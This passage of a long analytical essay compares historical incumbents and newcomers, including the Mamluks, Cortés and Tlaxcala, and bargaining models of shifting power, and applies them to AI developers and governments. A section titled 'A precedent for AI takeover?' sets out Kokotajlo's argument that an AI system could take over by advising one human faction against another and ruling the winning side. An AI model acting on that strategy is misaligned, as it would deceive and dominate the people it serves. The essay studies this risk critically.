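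The essay's point about limits is its strongest. An incumbent that worries about dynasties may design rules against them and miss the danger of a corps. The essay is less convincing when it concludes that loyalty wears off. The mamluks seem to have stayed loyal to al-Salih, who had bought, freed and enriched them. They owed his son nothing, and the son was threatening their careers. Al-Salih had attached them to himself and not to his dynasty or his office, so their loyalty ended with him. It is also an open question whether an AI system would have anything like a mamluk's fear of dismissal, and a medieval coup can't settle it.

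The essay also makes the regime seem more orderly than it was. It counts 47 sultans, for an average reign of nearly six years, but Humphreys (2005) counts 61 men and one woman, for an average closer to four. The rule against sons did not hold for the throne. Descendants of one sultan, Qalawun, occupied it for most of the century after 1279, though often as children whom the senior officers controlled. By either count of sultans, the group held power far more securely than any of its members did.

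The Ottoman sultan Selim I also tried co-optation after conquering Egypt in 1517. He gave the governorship to a mamluk commander who had defected to him, and he kept mamluk cavalry in his service. By the eighteenth century, mamluk households again dominated Egypt under a nominal Ottoman governor. Sievert (2006), reviewing *The Mamluks in Egyptian and Syrian Politics and Society*, reports one historian's argument that a leading household of that period dropped its chief because he was freeborn, but thinks the claim needs a wider range of evidence. If the argument is right, enslavement, once a means of controlling these men, had become the qualification for command.

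### Guns and rank

The Ottoman victory over the mamluks is also the standard example of a ruling class that would not adopt a new technology because its members would have lost rank. The historian David Ayalon made this case in *Gunpowder and Firearms in the Mamluk Kingdom* (1956). *Introduction of firearms to the land of Aladdin* (Crow 2009) summarizes Ayalon as tracing the mamluks' reluctance to the ruling class's rigid pride in its traditional way of fighting. Mamluks owed their position to fighting on horseback, and a soldier could not load a gun of that period on a moving horse. Adopting guns therefore meant either becoming infantry or giving the guns to people they looked down on.

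Ayalon showed that the mamluks had guns early. An eyewitness in Alexandria saw a cannon fire a large ball in the 1360s, and in December 1366 a commander in Cairo used artillery against his opponents. Ayalon put this about forty years behind Europe and sixty ahead of the Ottomans, and blamed the mamluks for wasting their lead. Historians now date the first Ottoman cannon to the later fourteenth century too, so the lead was shorter than he thought.

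The best evidence for his view comes from 1498. The young sultan al-Nasir Muhammad had built up a unit of about 500 black slaves with handguns, who had helped him survive two revolts. In February he let their commander wear clothes reserved for the mamluk elite and gave him a Circassian slave girl to marry. Most mamluks were then Circassian. The mamluks took up arms and killed the commander and about fifty of his men, losing two of their own. The sultan promised to stop arming black slaves. Race and competition for the sultan's money clearly mattered as well as rank, but nobody seems to have objected to the guns until the men who carried them began to rise in status.

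Robert Irwin attacked the wider argument in a chapter of Winter and Levanoni's *The Mamluks in Egyptian and Syrian politics and society* (2004). Irwin describes Qansuh al-Ghawri, the last important sultan, as crazy about guns. Al-Ghawri cast cannon throughout his reign and raised a new regiment of musketeers. When Selim invaded Syria in 1516, many of the handgunners were in Arabia and Yemen fighting the Portuguese, and many cannon were guarding Egypt's ports against a fleet that never came.

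Irwin gives five other reasons for the defeat at Marj Dabiq, north of Aleppo, in August 1516. The Ottomans had the larger army. The mamluk sultan, al-Ghawri, who was about eighty, died of a fit halfway through the battle. A senior commander, Khayrbak, led his wing off the field, and Selim later rewarded him with Egypt. The veterans resented charging the Ottoman lines while al-Ghawri held back his newer recruits. Some of the cavalry stopped to loot. At noon the mamluks still looked likely to win. Ottoman field guns caused more panic than damage, and a line of wagons chained together gave the mamluk horsemen more trouble than the gunfire did.

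At Raydaniyya, outside Cairo, in January 1517, the new Mamluk sultan dug in more than a hundred cannon mounted on carts, but the Ottomans rode around them and attacked from behind. Irwin thinks the sultan trusted his artillery too much, which made him too passive.

Ayalon had relied heavily on the chronicler Ibn Zunbul, in whose work mamluk officers make speeches against firearms as a coward's weapon. Ayalon thought this evidence settled the matter "beyond any shadow of doubt". Irwin objects that Ibn Zunbul wrote in the 1560s and 1570s, was probably a child at the time of the conquest, and invented the speeches. He calls Ibn Zunbul perhaps the Arab world's first historical novelist. Even Ibn Zunbul blamed traitors more than guns for the defeat.

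Most later writers side with Irwin. Sievert found him convincing, and Zouache (2015), in *Western vs. Eastern Way of War in the Late Medieval Near East*, concludes that the mamluks were not "culturally averse to firearms". Archaeologists have found powder horns and bullets in the citadel of Damascus, although they can't tell whether the bullets are mamluk or Ottoman. *Mounted Archery and Firearms* raises the more basic question of whether guns were better at the time. A trained archer could shoot about six arrows in the minute a gunner needed for one shot. The gun's advantage was that a man could learn to use it in a week, and an army that relied on a few thousand expensive horsemen had the most to gain from such quick training.

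The shortage of materials was probably a bigger obstacle than pride. Most of the timber, iron and copper lay north of the Mediterranean, much of it under Ottoman control. Al-Ghawri's officials looked for copper near Aqaba and found hardly any. From about 1507 the Ottomans sent him wood and copper to help against the Portuguese. A state can fail to absorb a capability it wants if its main rival controls the materials.

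Part of Ayalon's argument holds up. In *The Political Thinking of the "Virtuous Ruler," Qānṣūh al-Ghawrī* (2008), Irwin himself notes that the chronicler Ibn Iyas, who was of mamluk descent, disapproved of the new musketeers. But the Ottoman elite felt much the same. When a grand vizier gave his cavalry muskets in 1552, the men broke or lost them, complained that the powder dirtied their uniforms, and got their bows back. The Ottomans did better because they had the Janissaries, an infantry corps close to the sultan that could adopt guns without the cavalry's consent. The mamluk sultans tried to create such a corps out of slaves and foreigners, and in 1498 the cavalry killed its commander.

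The Janissaries later became a much clearer example of what Ayalon had in mind. By 1800 they were as much a privileged body of tradesmen and pensioners as an army. Sultan Selim III raised a separate force with European drill, and in 1807 the Janissaries and their auxiliaries overthrew him for it. His cousin Mahmud II waited until he had a loyal artillery corps, then shelled their barracks in 1826 and killed several thousand of them. For about twenty years the empire's own soldiers had blocked European drill, which the government knew it needed, and the empire lost a war to Russia in that time.

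### Cortés in Mexico

The Portuguese fleets that drew al-Ghawri's gunners away from Syria were part of a wider Iberian campaign of conquest. In April 1519 Hernán Cortés landed on the coast of Mexico with about 500 soldiers and 16 horses. Moctezuma, the Aztec emperor, ruled perhaps 200,000 people in his capital, Tenochtitlan, and several million more who owed him tribute. He sent Cortés gold, silver and featherwork, including a gold disc the size of a cartwheel, and politely asked him not to come to the capital.

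Spanish writers took Moctezuma's gifts to Cortés as a sign of fear or submission. Many historians now think the gifts were meant to show his superiority, because a Mexican ruler gave lavishly to display his wealth, and a guest who could not match the gifts accepted a lower rank. The written record does not settle this, since the conquerors wrote most of it. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish accounts recast the conquest as a just war. Cortés had reason to report that Moctezuma had handed over his empire voluntarily, because that made everyone who resisted afterwards a rebel.

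The Tlaxcalans also tried to make use of Cortés. Tlaxcala was an independent state that the Aztec empire had surrounded and cut off from salt and cotton. Its army fought the Spaniards for about two weeks in September 1519 before its leaders decided that the foreigners would be more useful as allies. Several thousand Tlaxcalans marched with Cortés into Tenochtitlan that November, where Moctezuma lodged them all in a palace. Moctezuma may have meant to keep Cortés there as a dependent or a curiosity, but by the Spanish account, Cortés took him prisoner within about a week.

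In May 1520, Spaniards in Tenochtitlan massacred unarmed nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. Moctezuma died, and the surviving Spaniards fought their way out at the end of June with heavy losses. They were a few hundred wounded men a long way from the sea. Tlaxcala could have killed them, and some of its leaders wanted to, but it took them in. Tlaxcalans later testified that their lords had first got Cortés to promise them a share of the spoils and freedom from tribute.

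Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan that autumn and killed Moctezuma's successor, who had ruled for about eighty days. Cortés came back in 1521 with around 900 Spaniards, boats he had built to control the lake, and tens of thousands of allied warriors from Tlaxcala and other cities that had changed sides. Tenochtitlan fell on 13 August, two years and four months after the landing.

Moctezuma tried most of the usual methods of absorbing a newcomer. He offered Cortés wealth, then hospitality, and watched him closely while hugely outnumbering him. But each offer suited Cortés's position at the time, and an alliance or an epidemic soon changed the balance of power. Bargaining theorists have formally explained why deals break down when power shifts this quickly. Speed does not explain everything, though. Tlaxcala had no more time than Moctezuma but did reach a bargain with Cortés, because it had less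 to lose by taking the risk.

### A precedent for AI takeover?

In a 2020 essay, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used Cortés, Francisco Pizarro, who conquered the Incas, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, to argue that an AI system could take over the world without being stronger than everyone else put together. He defended the argument in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. Each commander had a tiny fraction of the power of the region he attacked. Their weapons were better, but not overwhelmingly so, and Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment could have done the same. He thinks the rest was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the Spanish and Portuguese had picked up from earlier conquests and their opponents had no chance to learn. By analogy, an AI system might take over without miraculous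 technology, by advising one human faction against another and becoming the real ruler of the side that won.

Critics replied that disease was the main cause of these conquests. Kokotajlo answered that it played no part in Albuquerque's victories, and that even an epidemic that kills 90 percent of a state's people reduces its strength only about tenfold, which still leaves it far larger than a few hundred invaders. One critic, Matthew Barnett, argued that a state that loses nine people in ten also loses its chain of command, so its strength falls by much more than tenfold. Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests might happen only "in times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew it after reading three long histories.

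The order of events supports him in part. Smallpox arrived after the Spaniards had entered Tenochtitlan, seized its ruler and been thrown out, so it cannot explain how they got in. It also struck their allies in Tlaxcala, but it spared most of the Spaniards, who had caught it as children. Cortés began to choose successors to the lords who died, and epidemics over the next century left the native states less and less able to renegotiate. Disease may have contributed more to Spanish rule in 1600 than to the victory in 1521.

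The allies are a bigger problem for the argument. Kokotajlo accepts that about 98 percent of Cortés's army was Mexican and credits Cortés for this, since winning allies was part of the skill. But the same figure also means that a large coalition of enemies defeated the empire, rather than a small force alone, though a small and unusually well-armed group held a key position in it. This is still a warning about AI, but the danger would come from human factions who each expect to use the system against the others, as Tlaxcala expected to use Cortés.

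Choosing three successes also makes conquest look easier than it was. Pánfilo de Narváez was sent to arrest Cortés in 1520 and lost most of his men to him. In 1528 he marched into Florida with about 300 men, and only four of them reached Mexico, eight years later. Albuquerque himself failed to take Aden in 1513, which left the Red Sea open to his rivals.

Tlaxcala got more from its bargain than most. It kept its own government under the Spanish Crown, and its people escaped forced service to individual conquerors. But they paid some tribute after all and sent soldiers to Spanish wars as far away as Guatemala. The Crown dealt with Cortés much as Parliament later dealt with the Company. He had sailed against the orders of the governor of Cuba, so he was a rebel unless the Crown approved, and he needed ships, horses and recruits from Spanish ports. The Crown made him governor in 1522, took the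 government from him within a few years, and made him a marquis in 1529. He died near Seville in 1547, still petitioning the king for what he thought he was owed.

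## Why can a fast shift in power break a bargain?

By Tlaxcalan accounts, Cortés promised freedom from tribute when he was weak, but that freedom did not fully survive his victory. A weak party can promise almost anything, and the other side has to guess whether it will keep the promise once it is stronger. This commitment problem can break a deal that both sides would prefer to a fight, even when neither is lying about its present strength.

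### Why an elite might give away the vote

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) uses this problem to explain why ruling classes in nineteenth-century Europe gave poorer people the vote. Britain's ruling class widened the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, although poorer voters were likely to raise its taxes. Taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to almost 19 percent by 1927. Paying the poor not to revolt would seem to have been cheaper.

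In their model, a rich elite governs a poor majority that is too weak to revolt in most years. Occasionally the majority could overthrow the elite, though a revolution would destroy part of the country's wealth. The elite can respond by taxing itself and giving the money to the poor, up to a limit, because people move their assets out of the tax collector's reach if the rate gets too high. But the poor know that the payments will stop once the threat of revolution passes.

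The poor therefore value the offer at this year's payment plus whatever they can extract in later years of unrest. Let $q$ be the chance that any later year brings a credible threat, and let $\delta$ (delta) be the weight people give to next year's income relative to this year's. The offer is worth a fraction $1-\delta(1-q)$ of what the same payment would be worth if it came every year forever. If $\delta$ is 0.9 and a threat comes one year in ten, that is 19 percent. The vote is worth the whole amount because poor voters can set the tax every year. So an elite that cannot buy off a revolution with money may still stop it by giving up control over taxes. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1831 reform bill, told Parliament that he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow."

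Under the formula, if the poor can threaten the elite in eight years out of ten, the offer is worth 82 percent, and the elite probably doesn't need to extend the vote. A permanent threat makes the elite's promise believable because the elite will have the same reason to pay next year. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe in the late nineteenth century, got a welfare state before democracy. German men over 25 could vote from the 1870s, but for a parliament that could not appoint ministers.

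The evidence for this account is mixed. Castañeda Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2016), in *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies*, studied the local assemblies that Russia created during its reforms of the 1860s. Peasants got fewer seats in districts where they had rebelled more often, as the theory predicts. Reverse causation or poor records of unrest could produce this pattern falsely, so in a 2017 version Castañeda Dower and colleagues used differences in unrest that came from how common serfdom had once been. But what peasants received in later years did not fit the theory's central idea that representation works as a commitment.

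The broader historical record fits this theory less well. *Democracy by Mistake* reviews every democratisation since 1800 and finds that rulers may have deliberately chosen to share power in up to about a third of them. In more than two-thirds, they seem to have lost control through their own errors. Acemoglu and Robinson have also had to correct their central proposition, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) is a comment on the correction. The problem is in the middle range, where the poor might accept money today if they expect the vote next time, so the elite has some reason to gamble on delay. The basic logic survives, but it is better treated as an account of what a promise is worth than as a history of how most countries became democratic.

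### Powell's condition

In the British story the newcomers, the poor, are strong now and expect to be weak later. An incumbent facing a fast-rising newcomer is in the same position. *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) shows that models of coups, civil wars and wars between states share one mechanism. For example, a government weakened by a shock may offer rebels control of their region, but if it will probably recover next year, the rebels do better to fight while it is still weak. The mechanism also applies to American bureaucracy. A party that rarely wins elections may use a lucky victory to protect its policy with procedures that no party, itself included, can easily undo, because it expects its opponents to repeal anything simpler.

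In each case two sides divide a stream of benefits, and neither can bind itself to a future division. Either side can force a showdown, which settles the division permanently but destroys some of the benefits. If their relative strength never changed, they would always reach a deal. Suppose a showdown would destroy 20 percent of the benefits and the newcomer would win 30 percent of the time. The newcomer would then expect 24 percent of the original benefits from fighting (30 percent of the remaining 80), and the incumbent would expect 56 percent. The other 20 percent is the bargaining surplus, and any split of it leaves both sides better off than fighting would.

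To see what changes when power shifts, let the benefits be worth 1 each year and write:

- $\delta$ for the weight that both sides give to next year relative to this year, as before;
- $B = 1/(1-\delta)$ for the value today of all the benefits, this year's and every later year's;
- $M_1(t)$ for what the newcomer can secure for itself from year $t$ onwards by forcing a showdown in that year;
- $M_2(t)$ for what the incumbent can secure in the same way.

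Suppose the newcomer expects to be stronger next year and wants to persuade the incumbent not to strike now. This year it can offer everything, which is worth 1. Next year it will be able to secure $M_1(t+1)$ by force, so nobody will believe a promise that leaves it with less. The most it can credibly offer out of the future is what remains, $B - M_1(t+1)$, discounted by one year. The incumbent will therefore strike if

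$$M_2(t) > 1 + \delta\,[B - M_1(t+1)].$$

Since $1+\delta B$ is simply $B$, subtracting $M_1(t)$ from both sides and rearranging gives the condition as it appears in Powell (2006), *War as a Commitment Problem*:

$$\delta M_1(t+1) - M_1(t) > B - [M_1(t)+M_2(t)].$$

The left side is how much power the newcomer gains over one year, measured by what it could take. The right side is the bargaining surplus. If the shift is larger than the surplus, bargaining must fail, however well both sides understand the situation. In that case, what the incumbent can take now and what the newcomer can take next year add up to more than there is to divide.

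### A worked example

With the same numbers and $\delta$ at 0.9, $B$ is 10. Suppose the newcomer's chance of winning a showdown will rise from 30 to 80 percent within a year. If the incumbent strikes at once, it can expect $0.7 \times 0.8 \times 10 = 5.6$. If it waits, it gets at most all of this year's benefits, and after that only what the newcomer can't take by force. The newcomer will then be able to secure $0.8 \times 0.8 \times 10 = 6.4$, so waiting is worth at most $1 + 0.9 \times (10 - 6.4) = 4.24$. The incumbent therefore strikes, even though the fight destroys a fifth of the total benefits.

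If the same rise takes ten years, at five points a year, waiting can be worth about 7.4 to the incumbent, and a deal is possible. The incumbent could keep all the benefits for four years. The newcomer would accept this because waiting is worth 2.6 to it, compared with 2.4 for a showdown now. Its share of the benefits would then climb from 4 percent in the fifth year to 24 percent in the tenth, and would be 64 percent every year after that.

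| Newcomer's rise from 30 to 80 percent | $\delta$ | Incumbent strikes now | Most it can get by waiting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a year | 0.9 | 5.6 | 4.24 | Deal fails |
| Five points a year for ten years | 0.9 | 5.6 | About 7.4 | Deal possible |
| Five points a year for ten years | 0.99 | 56 | About 42 | Deal fails |

Even if the deal succeeds, the incumbent ends up with the smaller share. The theory is about when two sides can avoid a fight, and an incumbent may avoid one by giving up its position in an orderly way. Co-optation can therefore end in the incumbent's capture even when the bargain holds.

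Meeting more often would not save the deal in the first row. If the two sides renegotiated every month, each shift would be small, and Powell's condition might not hold in any month. But the newcomer would have only one year's benefits to hand over before it became strong, so the incumbent would still get at most 4.24. Whether the deal holds depends on how much the rising side can transfer before its promises lose their value. With these numbers, a rise spread evenly over three years still breaks the deal, but one spread over four does not.

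In the last row, the bargain breaks even when the rise is slow, because both sides care almost as much about the distant future as about today. The yearly shift in power stays well below the surplus, but the incumbent compares a showdown now with a future in which it ends up with the smaller share for ever. *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin, 2015) extends the theory to shifts over any number of periods and shows that a persistent shift can cause war even if it is slow.

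Krainin also finds that war may come only after a delay. Suppose that, with $\delta$ still at 0.99, both sides expect the ten-year rise to begin in five years. The incumbent does slightly better by sharing peacefully until just before the rise begins and then striking (a payoff of about 57, against 56 for striking at once), because fighting earlier would destroy benefits without any gain. A long peace is therefore weak evidence that the bargain will last.

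This partly answers a doubt Powell raised about his own mechanism. He suggested that differences in economic growth probably shift military power too slowly to explain wars in this way, although he conceded that it is very hard to put realistic numbers into such simple models. If slow shifts can be enough, uneven growth could still explain some wars. Much then depends on how patient real governments and companies are, which nobody has a good measure of. A government that expects to lose office in three years may behave as though $\delta$ were low, which in this model makes it easier to buy off and more willing to leave its successors in a worse position.

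### Build-ups that the other side can see

The argument so far has assumed that the newcomer's strength grows without anyone deciding to increase it. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a decision to invest in military capability, and rarely from economic growth alone. In *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, Kocher gives the example of West Germany and Japan, whose economies grew quickly relative to the American one in the 1980s. Neither built nuclear weapons or a very powerful army, and the United States never treated them as military threats.

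If the shift results from a choice, the incumbent can try to deter it. Weapons programmes take years to pay off, so a stronger state that sees one starting has time to attack before the weapons are ready. In the worked example, a newcomer that visibly starts a programme to reach 80 percent will provoke a showdown at 30 percent, from which it can expect 2.4. It can get at least as much by not starting, so it doesn't start and the peace holds. Debs and Monteiro conclude that when investment is perfectly transparent, the commitment problem does not lead to war.

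A newcomer that can hide its programme may try to present the incumbent with a finished capability. Knowing this, the incumbent may strike without proof, and so may attack someone who was building nothing. The main example given is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, when the Bush administration wrongly believed that Saddam Hussein was pursuing nuclear weapons. Critics have questioned how well the case fits. The political scientist David Lake, whom Kocher quotes, objected that everyone in the administration was "absolutely convinced" about the weapons, which is hard to describe as uncertainty. A defender of the model would have to reply that officials were certain without having conclusive evidence, but the model does not really distinguish a cautious government from one that has talked itself into a belief.

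The argument applies directly to AI, because some of what makes an AI developer stronger is easy to see and some is not. A large data centre needs land, power and thousands of chips, while a better training method may be known to only a few people. Deterrence also assumes that the newcomer can choose to stop, but a company that expects its competitors to carry on may think it cannot.

### Concessions that arm the other side

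A deal can itself cause the shift. Powell discusses bargaining over sources of strength, such as the Golan Heights, the high ground between Israel and Syria that Israel captured in 1967. A state that gives up such ground will be weaker at the next negotiation and will have to give up more. James Fearon, the political scientist whose models Powell was extending, found that the state will still concede rather than fight, as long as each concession shifts the balance only slightly. The stronger side takes a little at a time, only as much as the other will accept without going to war.

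The result breaks down if a single concession moves the balance a lot. Let $d$ be the share of the benefits that fighting destroys. Powell shows that, when both sides are patient, one side's chance of winning has to jump by about $d/(1-d)$ for fighting to be certain. If $d$ is 20 percent, that is 25 percentage points. The same threshold applies to an advantage from moving first. If each side's chance of winning is more than 25 points higher when it attacks than when the other attacks, a side that agrees to keep talking shifts a lot of power to its opponent, so neither can safely agree.

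Paine (2024), in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, applies this to rulers who let rivals into government. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, giving the poor the vote solves the ruler's problem because it makes his promise permanent. Paine argues that giving a rival a ministry, an army command or a province also makes the rival more dangerous. The ruler can then no longer trust a promise by the opposition to be content with its new post, because it will have good reason to use its extra strength to ask for more.

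Suppose, again, that fighting destroys 20 percent of the benefits and the opposition would win a revolt 30 percent of the time. If sharing power raises that chance to 60 percent, the ruler must from then on leave the opposition 48 percent of the benefits to keep it quiet, so he keeps 52. If he refuses and faces the revolt now, he can expect 56, so he would rather fight. If sharing power raised the opposition's chance only to 50 percent, he would keep 60 and agree to the deal. In the first case the ruler knowingly risks losing office, contrary to the common assumption that rulers will do anything to stay in power.

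Chad is an example of the danger. In 1979 an agreement split the presidency, the vice-presidency and the defence ministry among the three main warring parties, and promised to merge their armies. The armies had still not merged when the defence minister used his own troops against the government, and by 1982 he had won. African leaders seem to recognise this danger, since they often keep the defence ministry for themselves or give it to a member of their own party. Medieval kings had a slower version of the same problem. They were short of coin and paid their supporters in land, and the families who held it built up their own armies and fortunes. For centuries, the kings of France were weaker than some of their dukes.

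Paine finds two further effects, one that can lead to revolt and one that can help a deal hold. An opposition that expects to be much stronger after a deal may accept a small payment today and wait, so the ruler may delay, betting that it will keep waiting. Sometimes the opposition revolts when a prompt offer would have prevented it. But in countries where a ruler can cancel elections or dismiss a parliament, an opposition that gets no real power has little reason to trust any deal. There, the strength that makes the opposition dangerous may also make the ruler keep his word. Jordan's Muslim Brotherhood lacked that strength.

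The size of a shift in power therefore matters as much as its direction. A government that gives an AI company a small contract barely changes the balance of power, but letting the company run its intelligence analysis or its weapons may shift that balance by more than the bargaining surplus can offset. The government may not know this until the contract comes up for renewal.

### Testing the assumptions

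The models treat each side as one person, which Powell notes can hide a cause of war. Factions inside a country may be unable to commit to how they would divide a settlement among themselves, and the country may then go to war when a united government would have settled. In 1498 the mamluk cavalry attacked their own sultan's handgunners in a dispute of this type, since no promise from him would have protected the horsemen's rank for long. A company may likewise want a settlement with a government while its founders, investors and engineers each fear that the settlement will leave them worse off.

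Another assumption is that both sides know how strong they are and what they want. Most formal work on war before Powell's explained it by uncertainty. A state that doesn't know its opponent's strength has to choose between giving up a lot and offering less, which risks war. Uncertainty is surely part of the explanation, but it explains long wars badly, since after a few years the two sides usually know each other well. Learning more can even make war more likely. In the 1930s Britain made one concession after another to Hitler without knowing how much he wanted, and became more willing to fight as it found out. Days before the war, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote of Hitler's ambitions in the east that "I don't see any way of accommodating him."

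Uncertainty about the rising state's aims can also help a bargain hold. In *Hedging for Better Bets*, the declining state does not know whether the rising state's interests conflict with its own, and it can respond with limited containment, well short of war. Containment makes it less worthwhile for a hostile riser to pretend to be friendly, so a riser that keeps cooperating is easier to believe. In this model, a large power shift does not cause preventive war unless the decliner knows that the riser's goals are incompatible with its own. Powell assumes that the newcomer always wants as much as it can get, which may be too pessimistic about some companies and governments. But a friendly company may have a different owner or chief executive in five years, and the incumbent's earlier judgment of its aims would then be of little use.

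The calculation also assumes that the total benefits are fixed at 1 a year, and AI strains this assumption the most. If the benefits grow by a constant percentage, next year's are larger and count for more in today's decision. In the version of Acemoglu and Robinson's model where the economy grows, the growth factor multiplies the discount factor, so growth has the same effect as patience. With $\delta$ at 0.9 and growth of 10 percent a year, the effective discount factor is $0.9 \times 1.1 = 0.99$, and the second row of the table turns into the third. A ten-year rise in the newcomer's power, which was slow enough to bargain over without growth, is now too fast. In this model, growth increases the incentive to fight by making future benefits more valuable, although people often hope that having more for everyone will make the division easier.

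That result depends on growth continuing at the same rate after the fight. Suppose a fight would permanently cut growth from 10 to 5 percent and destroy 20 percent of the benefits. Striking is then worth about 10 to the incumbent, while peace is worth 100 to the two sides together. Even if the newcomer's chance of winning rose to 80 percent within a year, it could get only about 12 by fighting, so the incumbent could get as much as 88 by waiting. Almost any bargain would be better than a fight. This conclusion depends on the loss being permanent, because a bad year or two followed by a return to fast growth would change the sums much less.

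Peace also costs money, because a state may have to pay for armed forces every year to deter a rival. Powell shows that the state may prefer one war to paying for ever, even if power isn't shifting. An incumbent facing an AI company would similarly have to keep paying for inspectors, rival systems and staff who understand the technology. Whether seizing the company would be cheaper depends mainly on how much of its value would survive the seizure. A government that took over a uranium plant still had the plant, but the researchers at a seized AI developer might leave, and the growth the government had fought for would go with them.

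## Does AI move faster than institutions can respond?

In the earlier numerical example of Powell's condition, a bargain survives if the newcomer takes four years to rise but breaks if it takes three. Most incumbents in the historical record took much longer than that to settle with a newcomer. The ten contests below are ordered by the time between the newcomer's first use of its capability and a settled outcome.

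| Newcomer and incumbent | Start | Settled | Years | What the newcomer still needed from the incumbent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés and Moctezuma | Landing, 1519 | Fall of Tenochtitlan, 1521 | 2 | Lodging in the capital, for a few months | Displacement |
| East India Company and the Mughal emperor | Right to Bengal's taxes, 1765 | Payments to him stop, 1772 | 7 | Almost nothing | Capture |
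| Atomic scientists and the American government | Fission, 1938 | Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | 8 | Money, uranium, factories | State ownership, with the scientists co-opted |
| Mamluks and the sultans who bought them | Al-Salih's purchases, 1240s | Coup, 1250 | 10 or fewer | Pay and promotion | Capture |
| Business owners and the Chinese Communist Party | Late 1980s | Party constitution, 2002 | About 15 | Permission to do business | Co-optation |
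| Radio companies and the American government | Marconi's subsidiary, 1899 | Radio Act, 1927 | 28 | Frequencies free of interference | Co-optation |
| Telegraph companies and the British government | First railway line, 1838 | Post Office takeover, 1870 | 32 | Little, once Parliament had authorised them | Seizure, at a generous price |
| Printers and the English Crown | Caxton's press, 1476 | Charter, 1557 | 81 | A legal monopoly | Co-optation |
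| East India Company and Parliament | Right to Bengal's taxes, 1765 | Crown rule, 1858 | 93 | Charter renewals, loans, the navy, a home in Britain | Absorption |
| Industrialists and the House of Lords | About 1780 | After 1880 | About 100 | Titles | Co-optation by the House, though the landed families lost power |

The three newcomers that won did so within ten years. Of the seven institutions that kept or gained the final say, only the American government, with atomic energy, was as quick. The median time for the seven was 32 years.

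What a newcomer still needs from an incumbent probably matters more than how much time the incumbent has, though incumbents may need decades to respond and lose when they don't get them. Counting from 1765, the East India Company took seven years to free itself from the Mughal emperor and 93 years to lose to Parliament, with the same army and revenue. Parliament could move slowly because the Company kept needing charters and loans from it. The American government moved fast on atomic energy partly because it had paid for nearly all the work, so there was hardly a private owner to bargain with.

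Ten cases cannot settle this, and historians remember them largely because of how they ended. They leave out incumbents that crushed a newcomer in a few months and capabilities that never amounted to much. Losing also cuts an incumbent's response short, so the same pattern could appear even if speed had no effect on who won. The dates are disputable too. Counting American radio from the first regular broadcasts in 1920 gives seven years instead of 28, and counting the telegraph from Ronalds's offer to the Admiralty in 1816 gives 54 instead of 32. An incumbent that already has control can act almost at once, as Chinese regulators did when they stopped Ant's share sale ten days after Jack Ma's speech.

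### Why willing incumbents are slow

The political scientist Michael Horowitz explains in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) why armed forces often fail to adopt innovations they want, looking at what each unit costs and how much they must reorganise to use it. Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but fit existing command structures fairly well. Suicide bombing costs almost nothing, yet while several newer groups adopted it, the Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland and ETA in Spain, which had long-established methods, did not. Aircraft carriers were expensive and disruptive. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but the United States and Japan had overtaken Britain by 1941.

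Horowitz expects reorganisation to be hardest for a force that defines its purpose narrowly, spends little on experiments, and has gone a long time without an upheaval such as a lost war. The mamluk cavalry fits this description fairly well, as do many organisations that now want to use AI. An AI subscription is cheap, but using AI well may mean changing who checks whose work and which departments exist, and a company founded five years ago has much less to change.

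Jeffrey Ding, also a political scientist, makes a related argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He studies general-purpose technologies, which keep improving and have uses in most industries. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, but Ding argues that the United States gained more because it spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries. It had many ordinary mechanical engineers who could adapt these methods to each factory.

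Adapting to a new technology can take decades. The economic historian Paul David found that American factories drew less than 5 percent of their mechanical power from electric motors around 1900 and about half around 1920. The large gains in productivity came mainly in the 1920s, after owners redesigned their buildings to suit machines with their own small motors.

According to Ding's theory, a country with many competent engineers and good technical standards can beat the country that invented the best AI model. That favours large incumbents, but only if they have decades to adapt. Both theories also assume that people do the adapting. AI systems that could do an average engineer's work would remove part of the delay.

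### AI's pace in late 2026

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text, or token, across a very large collection of documents. The pretraining loss is its average error on text it has not seen:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and $N$ is the number of tokens. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of this measure. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. As the loss fell from 0.99 to 0.76, the typical probability of the right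 token rose from about 37 to 47 percent. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, leaving out one internal model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. By comparison, most measures in one draft American law would take 18 months to start, according to the newsletter Transformer.

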